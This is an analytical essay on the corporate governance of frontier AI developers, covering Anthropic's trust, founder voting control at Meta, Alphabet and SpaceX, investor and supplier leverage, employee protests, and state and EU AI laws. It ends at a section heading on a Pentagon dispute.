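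The vacancy dates from August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic while they serve. That rule is less reassuring if a trustee can go straight to a senior job at the company. Cuéllar may have been independent as a trustee, but any successor who hopes for a similar offer has a reason not to annoy the people who would make it. A waiting period of a few years would be a simple remedy.

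Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that the founders helped choose the first trustees, which could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trust's independence. The trustees elect new members themselves, so every later appointment traces back to that first group. With four in office, three can appoint the fifth. According to Zinner, they must now give the board's nominating committee advance notice of an appointment.

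Apart from appointments, most of the trustees' known work is advisory. Kahn writes that they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, particularly those about the risks of AI. They reportedly did so on the limited rollout of Mythos, one of the company's most capable models. They could not have vetoed the February 2026 change to Anthropic's safety policy. Under the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

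The trustees also have a small public platform. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress towards its mission, ends with about two pages of commentary from the trust. Anthropic has promised to publish such a report every year, which is more than Delaware requires. If the trustees ever lost confidence in the company's leaders, they could say so in their commentary without having to win a vote, and public criticism might do more damage than a private warning.

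Anthropic's trustees would have a hard time stopping a particular release. Suppose they learn on Monday that a model due to launch on Friday has weak safeguards. They can call the chief executive and the directors, and they can threaten to replace three directors at once, and perhaps a fourth. The new directors would then have to read the evidence and persuade a majority of the board to intervene before Friday. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could order a delay in the same situation. Anthropic's trustees are better placed to handle slower problems, such as a chief executive who takes bigger risks every year, because they can change the board one seat at a time and do not work alongside the managers they are judging.

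The trustees and the founders have not yet disagreed strongly enough to use their votes, so nobody knows whether the trustees would insist on a director the founders opposed or quietly choose someone acceptable to both. Fried told Gioino in June that other companies might copy the arrangement if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

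## Companies whose founders or parent company hold the votes

Anthropic's founders can win almost any shareholder vote, but a trust chooses most of the directors. At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, the founders control shareholder votes and choose the directors. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, and Page and Brin own less than 11% of Alphabet, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Musk owns a little under half of SpaceX but has more than 80% of the votes.

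### How extra votes separate control from ownership

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns ten of them, with ten votes each, and other people own the remaining 90, with one vote each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%, while owning 10% of the company. In general, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the shares, at *k* votes each, has this fraction of the votes:

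*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

This is more than half whenever *s* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). At ten votes per share, 9.1% of the company is enough.

Such a founder can still lose control by selling shares, because ten-vote shares usually become one-vote shares when someone else buys them. If the founder in the example sells one share, they keep 90 of 181 votes, just under half. The founder's votes would also fall below half if the company issued eleven new one-vote shares to raise money. Non-voting shares avoid both problems. If the company gives shareholders one non-voting share per existing share, the founder can sell all ten of theirs, own only 5% of the company and keep 53% of the votes.

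Meta announced a plan like this, using a new class of nonvoting stock, in October 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had 60.6% of the votes and wanted to keep control while funding his philanthropic organisation with Meta stock and preparing for a possible state wealth tax. A committee of directors negotiated with him for months and at one point talked about resigning. The deal depends on his staying for eight years, according to *Zuckerberg strikes deal with Meta's board to stay in California* (Barrett, 2026). *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) notes that Meta can use the new shares to buy companies and recruit AI researchers without diluting his voting power.

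Zuckerberg's control of Meta was not in immediate danger. Gerut found that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares before he lost his majority. The tax bill might have been $12 billion, according to *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026). Selling enough stock to pay it, at about $600 a share, would have reduced his share of the vote by less than two percentage points. The new shares matter more over decades, because he could give away or sell half his stake without losing any votes.

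### The five questions, and the right to sue, at four companies

Microsoft is a useful contrast because it has one class of shares with one vote each, and no shareholder has anywhere near a majority.

| Question | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors? | Zuckerberg (about 61% of votes) | Page and Brin (52.7% of Alphabet's votes) | Musk (more than 80% of SpaceX's votes) | Dispersed shareholders |
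| Who can remove the chief executive? | The board, which Zuckerberg elects | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin elect | Holders of ten-vote shares, mostly Musk | The board |
| Who is informed? | Zuckerberg, then the other directors | Google's executives, then Alphabet's board | Musk, then the other directors | Executives, then the board |
| Who can overrule a release? | The board, if Zuckerberg lets it | Alphabet's chief executive or board | The board, if Musk lets it | The board |
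| Who can change the charter? | The board and Zuckerberg | The board, Page and Brin | The board and Musk | The board and a shareholder majority |
| What stake does a derivative suit require? | One share | One share | 3% of the company | One share |

In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf, usually for breaking their fiduciary duty.

Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders and cannot choose its own overseers. Its head answers to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, whom Alphabet's board can dismiss. Its published policy does not make clear who approves a release, but whoever does would be working for Pichai. Page had 27.4% of Alphabet's votes in April 2026 and Brin had 25.3%, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Together they have a majority, so the other shareholders could decide whether to replace Pichai only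 if Page and Brin, who have run a company together since 1998, disagreed.

Musk can control SpaceX without anyone else's agreement. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June, put his share of the votes after the company listed its shares at about 82.4%. *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn't Elon Musk* (Chittum, 2026) put it at about 85% in October. Holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, elect 51% of the directors on their own. Only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and because he owns most of the Class B shares, they cannot do so without his consent.

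SpaceX's other shareholders would struggle to challenge its decisions. To bring a derivative suit, they need 3% of the company's shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price, whereas shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation in Delaware need at most $2 million of stock to sue over its public benefit. They must also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. A careless decision to release a dangerous model would probably not qualify. The bylaws also forbid class actions and jury trials, and send disputes to a Texas business court or, if another court refuses to transfer them there, to arbitration. To put most proposals to a shareholder vote, a proposer must have held 3% of the shares for six months and must canvass holders of 67% of the votes.

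A federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company, but SpaceX expects legal challenges to the rules on proposals and concedes that courts might strike down parts of the other limits.

Shareholder lawsuits matter because they have changed founders' plans when votes could not. Facebook, as Meta was then called, proposed non-voting shares in 2016 to preserve Zuckerberg's control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, days before he was due to testify. A committee of directors had negotiated that plan, as another committee did with the 2026 plan, so having a committee does not by itself protect the new plan from a lawsuit. The 2026 committee's threat to resign probably gave it more influence than its votes did, because Zuckerberg could have replaced its members but could not have restored the appearance of independent approval.

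Musk has less power at Tesla, which he also runs. He has only about 20% of the votes there, and a proposed merger with SpaceX would need approval from the holders of a majority of all Tesla shares. Independent directors at each company are considering the merger without him because he has a conflict of interest. They had not agreed on terms by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026).

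Final oversight of Microsoft rests with a dispersed group of shareholders, which can make it weak. The largest are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which invest other people's savings, also own shares in Microsoft's competitors, and rarely lead challenges to management. Day to day, Microsoft's chief executive may have as much authority over AI as Zuckerberg has at Meta. But if he made a disastrous decision, the board could dismiss him without his consent, and shareholders could replace a board that refused.

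### What other shareholders asked for

In June 2026 a Canadian church pension plan asked Alphabet to write AI oversight into the charter of its board's audit committee. The proposal covered "responsible development and deployment" of AI and its risks to human rights, according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. The proposal received 3.7% of the vote.

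Alphabet doesn't publish voting results by share class, so *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates how other shareholders voted by assuming that every vote from ten-vote shares was cast as the board recommended, then subtracting those votes. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the vote totals for a similar estimate of Meta's May meeting.

| Proposal | Company | Total support | Estimated support without ten-vote shares |
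|---|---|---|---|
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | Alphabet | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | Alphabet | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | Meta | 10.1% | 33% |
| Assessment of chatbots' effects on data protection | Meta | 6.6% | 21% |
| Publish results by share class | Meta | 20.1% | 65% |
| One vote per share | Alphabet | 31.1% | 96% |
| One vote per share | Meta | 26.4% | 85% |

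The estimates would be too high if some holders of ten-vote shares supported a proposal. The founders also do not own all of these shares, although Alphabet's directors and executives own 92% of the company's ten-vote shares.

None of the AI proposals would have passed if every share had carried one vote. About eight in nine of the votes not held by Alphabet's founders went against the audit committee proposal or abstained, so the founders did not block something that outside investors wanted. Those investors may have thought the board was already doing the job. In opposing the proposal, Alphabet cited a risk and compliance committee that the board had formed in October 2025 and that met once that year. Alphabet had agreed to create such a committee earlier in 2025 to settle a derivative suit over antitrust violations, not because of a shareholder vote.

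Outside shareholders overwhelmingly disagree with the founders about the voting structure but cannot change it. At Meta, they apparently also wanted the company to publish vote results by share class. ICCR (2026), a coalition of mostly religious investors, published the case for that proposal, which would not have changed anyone's voting rights. Zuckerberg's votes were enough to defeat it, so outsiders still have to estimate how often his votes decide the outcome. Even if such a proposal passes, it is normally a request that the board can decline.

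### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders tried to limit their owner's control from the start, making an ethics board a condition of Google's purchase of the London laboratory in 2014. The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that the two sides had signed an agreement giving such a board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Google never published the agreement or the names of the board's members.

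Over the following years DeepMind's leaders also asked for a separate legal structure, of the kind nonprofit groups use, because they thought a single company should not control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had refused and that the talks were over. DeepMind had little bargaining power by then. It was losing a lot of money, and Google had forgiven about £1.1 billion of its debt in 2019. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research teams, to form Google DeepMind.

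Google had understandable reasons to refuse. It had paid for years of research and would have given up control just as the results became valuable. DeepMind's founders could have demanded independence in 2014, when they could still refuse to sell, but afterwards their main threat was to resign. They may also have gained computing power and time to do research without needing customers, which a weaker owner could not have offered.

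The ethics board is the more worrying of the two. Google does not seem to have openly broken its promise, but the agreement is secret, so nobody outside can tell whether it still applies, who could enforce it, or whether anyone ever waived it. Ben & Jerry's independent directors at least had publicly known rights that they could defend in court.

### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that, according to state records, xAI had given up this status by May 2024. The company had not announced the change. Musk had sued OpenAI for the first time in February 2024, accusing it of abandoning its own public mission, and later withdrew the suit.

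xAI then bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX accounts for both as deals between companies "under common control", since Musk controlled all of them. xAI's public purpose had therefore gone well before the merger, and SpaceX's investors never had to decide whether to keep it.

The public probably lost little in legal terms from the change, because members of the public generally cannot enforce a benefit corporation's purpose. The change was also notably easy to make. xAI had never been a charity, so it needed only the consent of its own shareholders, and Musk controlled the company. OpenAI, because it was a charity, needed more than a year of talks with two attorneys general before it could restructure.

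Both episodes suggest judging a controlling owner's promise by whether someone the owner cannot replace must agree before it lapses. DeepMind's founders believed the ethics board filled that role but could not show it to anyone, and no one ever had that role at xAI.

### Whether founders should have this much control

Musk defended his control in July 2026 by saying he needed it to "focus on long term", meaning five to ten years, because public companies are under constant pressure to produce good quarterly results (interview with The Economist, reported by Webull). Alphabet's board likewise argues that the company's share structure gives it strategic flexibility. Such control could help with safety, because a founder who wants to delay a model for six months can accept a bad quarter without fearing for their job, and an investor cannot buy up the shares and install someone more impatient.

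Founder control also makes it clear who is responsible for decisions at Meta and xAI. But Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the responsible person to have something to lose. Zuckerberg and Musk could lose money and reputation through a bad decision, but not their positions.

Investors have earned good returns from such companies, at least at first. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The extra votes did not necessarily cause the difference, because the founders of the most promising companies can demand them and investors who want the shares accept.

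The advantage also seems to fade. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared companies whose extra votes lasted forever with companies whose extra votes expired. The two groups had similar valuations when they listed, but after seven years or more the companies with permanent extra votes were worth much less. A founder may be the best person to run a company at 30 but not at 50. Neither set of figures measures safety, since a reckless release that harms people outside the company can still be good for its share price.

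Outside investors object most to being unable to remove a founder who turns out to be wrong. In May 2026 the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and California's largest public pension fund wrote to SpaceX with six complaints, listed by Texas Lawbook. The complaints included the restrictions on removing Musk, extra votes that never expire, and his holding three top posts while leading several other companies. SpaceX concedes in its list of risks that Musk does not work for it full time, and its charter lets him own businesses that compete with it.

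I don't expect a founder's judgment to be worse than a typical board's. It may well be better informed, since Musk and Zuckerberg follow their companies' AI work much more closely than a part-time director can. But Zuckerberg has spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality, an investment that many shareholders disliked and that has yet to pay off. Shareholders can sell if they think a founder is making a similar mistake with AI, but people outside the company who bear the risk have no similar way to avoid it.

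Founders also die or retire. At SpaceX, a Class B share generally drops to one vote when its owner transfers it, but the charter exempts some transfers within a family. Musk's heirs might therefore inherit control of xAI without having worked there. At Anthropic, the share that gives the founders their majority at least disappears once too few of them remain in Founder LLC, the company that holds it.

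## Investors, suppliers and employees: power without formal authority

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg can outvote every other shareholder in their companies, but they still need money, chips and engineers to build a model. Investors, suppliers or employees who threaten to withhold these can sometimes settle questions on which they have no vote. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft did this in November 2023, although the board was legally free to ignore them.

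### Exit, voice and credible threats

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a declining organisation by leaving (exit) or by staying and complaining (voice). Managers listen more closely to people who could leave, so the possibility of exit strengthens voice. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first and the organisation loses its best critics, although loyalty keeps some of them arguing for longer.

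A threat to leave is credible if the company could not quickly replace what it would lose, and if whoever makes the threat could afford to carry it out. Suppose Tern Systems, the hypothetical company, rents all its chips from one supplier. The chips earn Tern $100 million a month, and finding replacements would take six months. If the supplier threatens to leave unless Tern skips a round of safety tests, refusing could cost Tern $600 million. But the supplier would lose $40 million in rent for every month the chips stood idle. If it could find a new tenant within a month, Tern should take the threat seriously. If finding one would take a year, the supplier would be risking $480 million, and Tern might reasonably doubt the threat.

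Employees also have to coordinate, because a company can usually replace one engineer. Many must threaten to leave together, and each must believe that the others would go.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains real authority by knowing more than the superior. Investors, suppliers and employees can also gain it by being hard to replace, and a board cannot regain that authority by becoming better informed.

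### Investors who set OpenAI a deadline

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports at the time, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. They wanted it to become a more ordinary for-profit company and remove the cap on their returns.

The next funding round, in March 2025, had a tighter deadline. OpenAI agreed to raise up to $40 billion, mostly from the Japanese investment company SoftBank, which announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025. None of these investors could elect a director of the nonprofit, which was free to refuse any restructuring. But a refusal could have cost OpenAI $20 billion when it was spending far more than it earned.

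The investors got only part of what the original plan had offered. In May 2025, under pressure from two attorneys general, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. SoftBank could have used this as a reason to pay less, but kept to the deal. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October, two months before the deadline, and SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its share in December. Investors now own ordinary shares with no cap on returns, but the nonprofit still appoints the directors.

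The deadline probably affected the attorneys general as well as OpenAI. They could win concessions by delaying, since each month brought OpenAI closer to losing the money. But blocking the restructuring altogether would have badly damaged the finances of the charity they were supposed to protect.

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure. Besides its stake in the company, Microsoft got a promise from OpenAI to buy $250 billion of its cloud services.

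### When a supplier is also a shareholder, a lender and a rival

Anthropic's largest business partners hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters. But many of them also sell the company computing power, and some lend it money or compete with it.

| Company | Shares in Anthropic | Further finance | Computing power | Competes with Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% after the listing | Up to $15 billion | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Yes, with its own models |
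| Google | 13.4% after the listing | Up to $10 billion | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Yes, through Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | Yes | None reported | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | Yes, and it owns part of OpenAI |
| Broadcom | Bought about $1 billion in November 2026 | Up to $42 billion | Leases chips to Anthropic | No, but it helps design Google's chips |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the minimum payments to the three cloud companies. Anthropic owes this money even if it doesn't use the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver that capacity. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, except for some undelivered capacity at Microsoft.

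If Anthropic held back its best model for six months because of a safety problem, Google could not vote against the delay. But Google's promise of further finance depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer the money if revenue falls short. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets. Outsiders cannot work out how long a delay would make it miss one, because the company blacked out the figures in the contracts it filed (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Amazon's $15 billion instead becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones under the two companies' commercial agreements.

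Both companies also agreed to limit their ownership, Amazon to 12% and Google to 14.99%, but each can waive its own limit, so these caps protect Anthropic less than they appear to. Amazon held more than 12% after the listing.

Broadcom's terms become harsher when Anthropic is in trouble. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and will accept notes, or promises to pay later, in place of some of the rent. The notes can cover about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion lease, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. They normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during the contract's "Breach Period", and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. Over five years, $1 billion of rent paid with notes would grow to a debt of about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. Certain defaults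 could also make much of the lease due at once and restrict Anthropic's use of notes to pay it. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that Broadcom's roles as supplier and lender create "potential conflicts of interest".

Anthropic is much less dependent on its suppliers' money than these terms suggest. Mowshowitz calculated in October that it had $131 billion on hand, and Zinner reports that the listing and a private share sale brought in about $117 billion more. Its commitments for the twelve months after September 2026 came to $70.7 billion, less than a third of that combined sum. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson also concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power. Anthropic is more exposed over a longer period, because its total commitments are roughly $900 billion.

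Chips are harder to replace than money, and one of Anthropic's suppliers can withdraw them quickly. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, the part of Musk's SpaceX that develops the Grok models. It expected to be paying about $3.1 billion a month by December 2026. After the first few months of 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Musk, who controls SpaceX, could then take a large amount of computing power away from Anthropic, a competitor, without owning any of its shares. SpaceX would lose payments of about $37 billion a year, but it could probably find another customer while AI companies are short of chips.

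Zinner rightly cautions that a supplier can hold contractual rights without having used them to pressure Anthropic. There is no public evidence that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom or SpaceXAI has done so. But they may not need to threaten Anthropic, because its managers know the terms and can work out what a long delay would cost.

### The clause on artificial general intelligence

Although OpenAI was the weaker company, its agreement with Microsoft once let its nonprofit's directors end Microsoft's rights to new technology by declaring that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power.

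OpenAI's public definition of AGI left a great deal to the directors' judgment. A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which The Information reported on in December 2024, set a more concrete test. It counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that test, directors who wanted to keep a dangerous model from Microsoft would first have had to show that it could generate those profits.

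Under the restructuring of October 2025, OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached had not changed.

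Microsoft and OpenAI revised the agreement again two months later. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now runs through 2032, and OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from that phrase that the clause no longer has any effect. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, reads it the same way.

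Microsoft also gave up the exclusivity of its licence, and OpenAI can sell its models through rival clouds. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reports at least three revisions to the terms since the start of 2025.

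OpenAI's other options probably helped it get these terms. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's own AI chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not sue. In 2019 OpenAI had far fewer places to get computing power on that scale. Microsoft still has a strong position, since OpenAI (2026) describes it as the company's primary cloud partner and OpenAI's products generally reach Microsoft's cloud first.

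The board's power over Microsoft therefore shrank in steps. It depended first on the board's own judgment, then on a profit test, and then on a claim that outside experts had to verify. Since April 2026, no one's declaration appears to affect Microsoft's rights. The loss may be small in practice, because the directors never used the clause and Microsoft would have had strong reasons to fight them in court. But the clause was one of the few contractual terms that let a mission board withhold a technology from an investor, and the two companies removed it in private negotiations.

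### Protests that changed a decision

Employees often know more than investors or suppliers about what a company is building. Since 2023, they have succeeded most in changing how companies treat employees.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. At least one researcher had refused, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Within about a week of the report, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not take back their shares. This was an easy case for the protesters, because the rule was embarrassing to defend and OpenAI gave up little by dropping it.

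The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

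California adopted part of this approach in SB 53, its frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. The law bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly pass the reports to their directors. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on older laws. The letter was one of several influences on the law, and it is hard to say how much it contributed.

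### Protests that did not

In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of the OpenAI team that worked on controlling future AI systems much smarter than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and did not reverse course.

That same month, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5% of the laboratory's staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. They did not threaten to leave, and Time reported in August that they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

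In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees tried to influence the company through the courts. They asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission. A few weeks later, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end that control, mainly under pressure from the two attorneys general, whom the former employees may have helped to persuade.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, attracted far more attention when he resigned in September 2026 over what MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) describes as unsafe development practices. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". His post had more than 115 million views within days.

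Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of its shares. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but a warning about the whole industry could hurt their value. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what some insiders fear, but weak evidence of misconduct at Anthropic.

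Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing whether its models behave as intended, stayed at the company and voiced his concerns instead of resigning. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he publicly agreed with Coxon and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger kept his job, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates more open criticism than OpenAI's old exit agreements allowed.

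Days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its most capable models more slowly. He also promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Nobody has shown that the resignation caused Amodei's commitment. It may have influenced the timing, but he could hardly have prepared such a commitment in a few days. Anthropic did not change its position on the question that made Coxon leave. Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus, filed the following month, to mean that the company will bring in the evaluators but will not slow down on its own.

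None of these protests is known to have delayed a model. A company can replace one researcher who has been there for four months, however many people read his post. By contrast, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit together in 2023, they had one clear demand and another employer ready to hire them.

### Shares that tie staff to the valuation

Employees at AI companies receive much of their pay in shares, and until a company is listed they can usually sell only when it arranges a sale. In October 2025 OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. An employee about to sell $4 million of shares would lose $400,000 if a safety delay cut the valuation by 10%, and would probably consider that loss before asking for a delay.

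An employee who has already sold several million dollars of shares can afford to resign or speak out. Staff are therefore probably easiest to silence just before their shares vest or a share sale takes place, and a company that sets the dates of its sales has some control over when its critics are free to speak. OpenAI once had the power to exclude former employees from these sales, but it said in June 2024 that it would treat them the same as current staff.

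Anthropic has given employees another reason to stay. They lose their new voting stock if they go to work for a competitor, Rijo reports. This sensibly keeps rivals from having a say in Anthropic's affairs. But the employees with the best offers elsewhere can most credibly threaten to leave, and they would lose their vote if they did.

### Whose interests the pressure serves

Such pressure is arguably a useful check. A founder with most of the votes, or a board that chooses its own members, still has to keep engineers, lenders and chip suppliers willing to work with the company. These groups are well informed, have different interests, and can act faster than a court. At SpaceX, where shareholders can do very little, the engineers may be the only people inside the company whom Musk has to persuade.

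The power of investors, suppliers and employees is a good argument that founders cannot do whatever they like, but a much weaker reason to expect safe decisions. Investors used their power over OpenAI to get the cap on their returns removed, and Microsoft used its power to secure its licence and payments. OpenAI's staff got back the chief executive they wanted and, later, fairer terms for leaving. Some employees have also made real sacrifices to argue for the public, but those who did so alone changed little. People outside the company whom a model might harm have almost nothing to withhold. They can refuse to use the model, but that does not protect them from what others do with it.

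Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the money behind AI "bets on speed" and prevents the companies from slowing down. They cite an estimate that in eleven months Anthropic entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power. Their conclusion is too strong for short pauses. Amazon and Google can collect their minimum payments even if Anthropic leaves the chips idle, so as suppliers they would lose little from a pause of a few months. Anthropic would bear most of the cost, because it would be paying for computing power that earned less. It could afford such a pause with its present cash, but a pause of several years would be very hard to finance.

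The same contracts could be used to promote safety. Google already ties funding to revenue, and Amazon ties it to computing capacity. A lender could also withhold the next payment until independent testers had examined a new model, which would give Anthropic a strong reason to cooperate. No reported term in Anthropic's agreements sets such a condition. An investor who wanted one would have to accept that it might delay the revenue that repays the investment.

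## Governments as the last overseer, and who oversees them

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models within hours, whereas no protest by employees has visibly delayed a model. A government can make an AI developer disclose what it is doing, punish it afterwards, or stop a release. The new AI statutes mostly provide for disclosure and punishment. When US officials stopped releases in 2026, they either simply asked the developer or relied on export rules that nobody had used against an AI model before.

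### What the AI statutes allow

California, New York and the European Union have each passed rules for the most capable models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Strictest duties fall on | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations |
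| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

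The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about ten minutes, whereas the EU could fine it $1.5 billion. Disclosure probably matters more than the fines, because it gives journalists, investors and lawyers something to hold the company to. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and from 2028 will require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit of whether they follow their own policies. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

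New York nearly went further. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

In the EU, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a model's risk or take the model off the European market if the Commission's own evaluation raises serious concerns. It can also fine a developer that refuses. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, though it is unlikely to do so over one model.

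The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the US attorney general to sue states over AI laws the attorney general considers unconstitutional. Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025) adds that the order ties some federal funding to states' AI legislation. Congress could override the state laws by passing a national one.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

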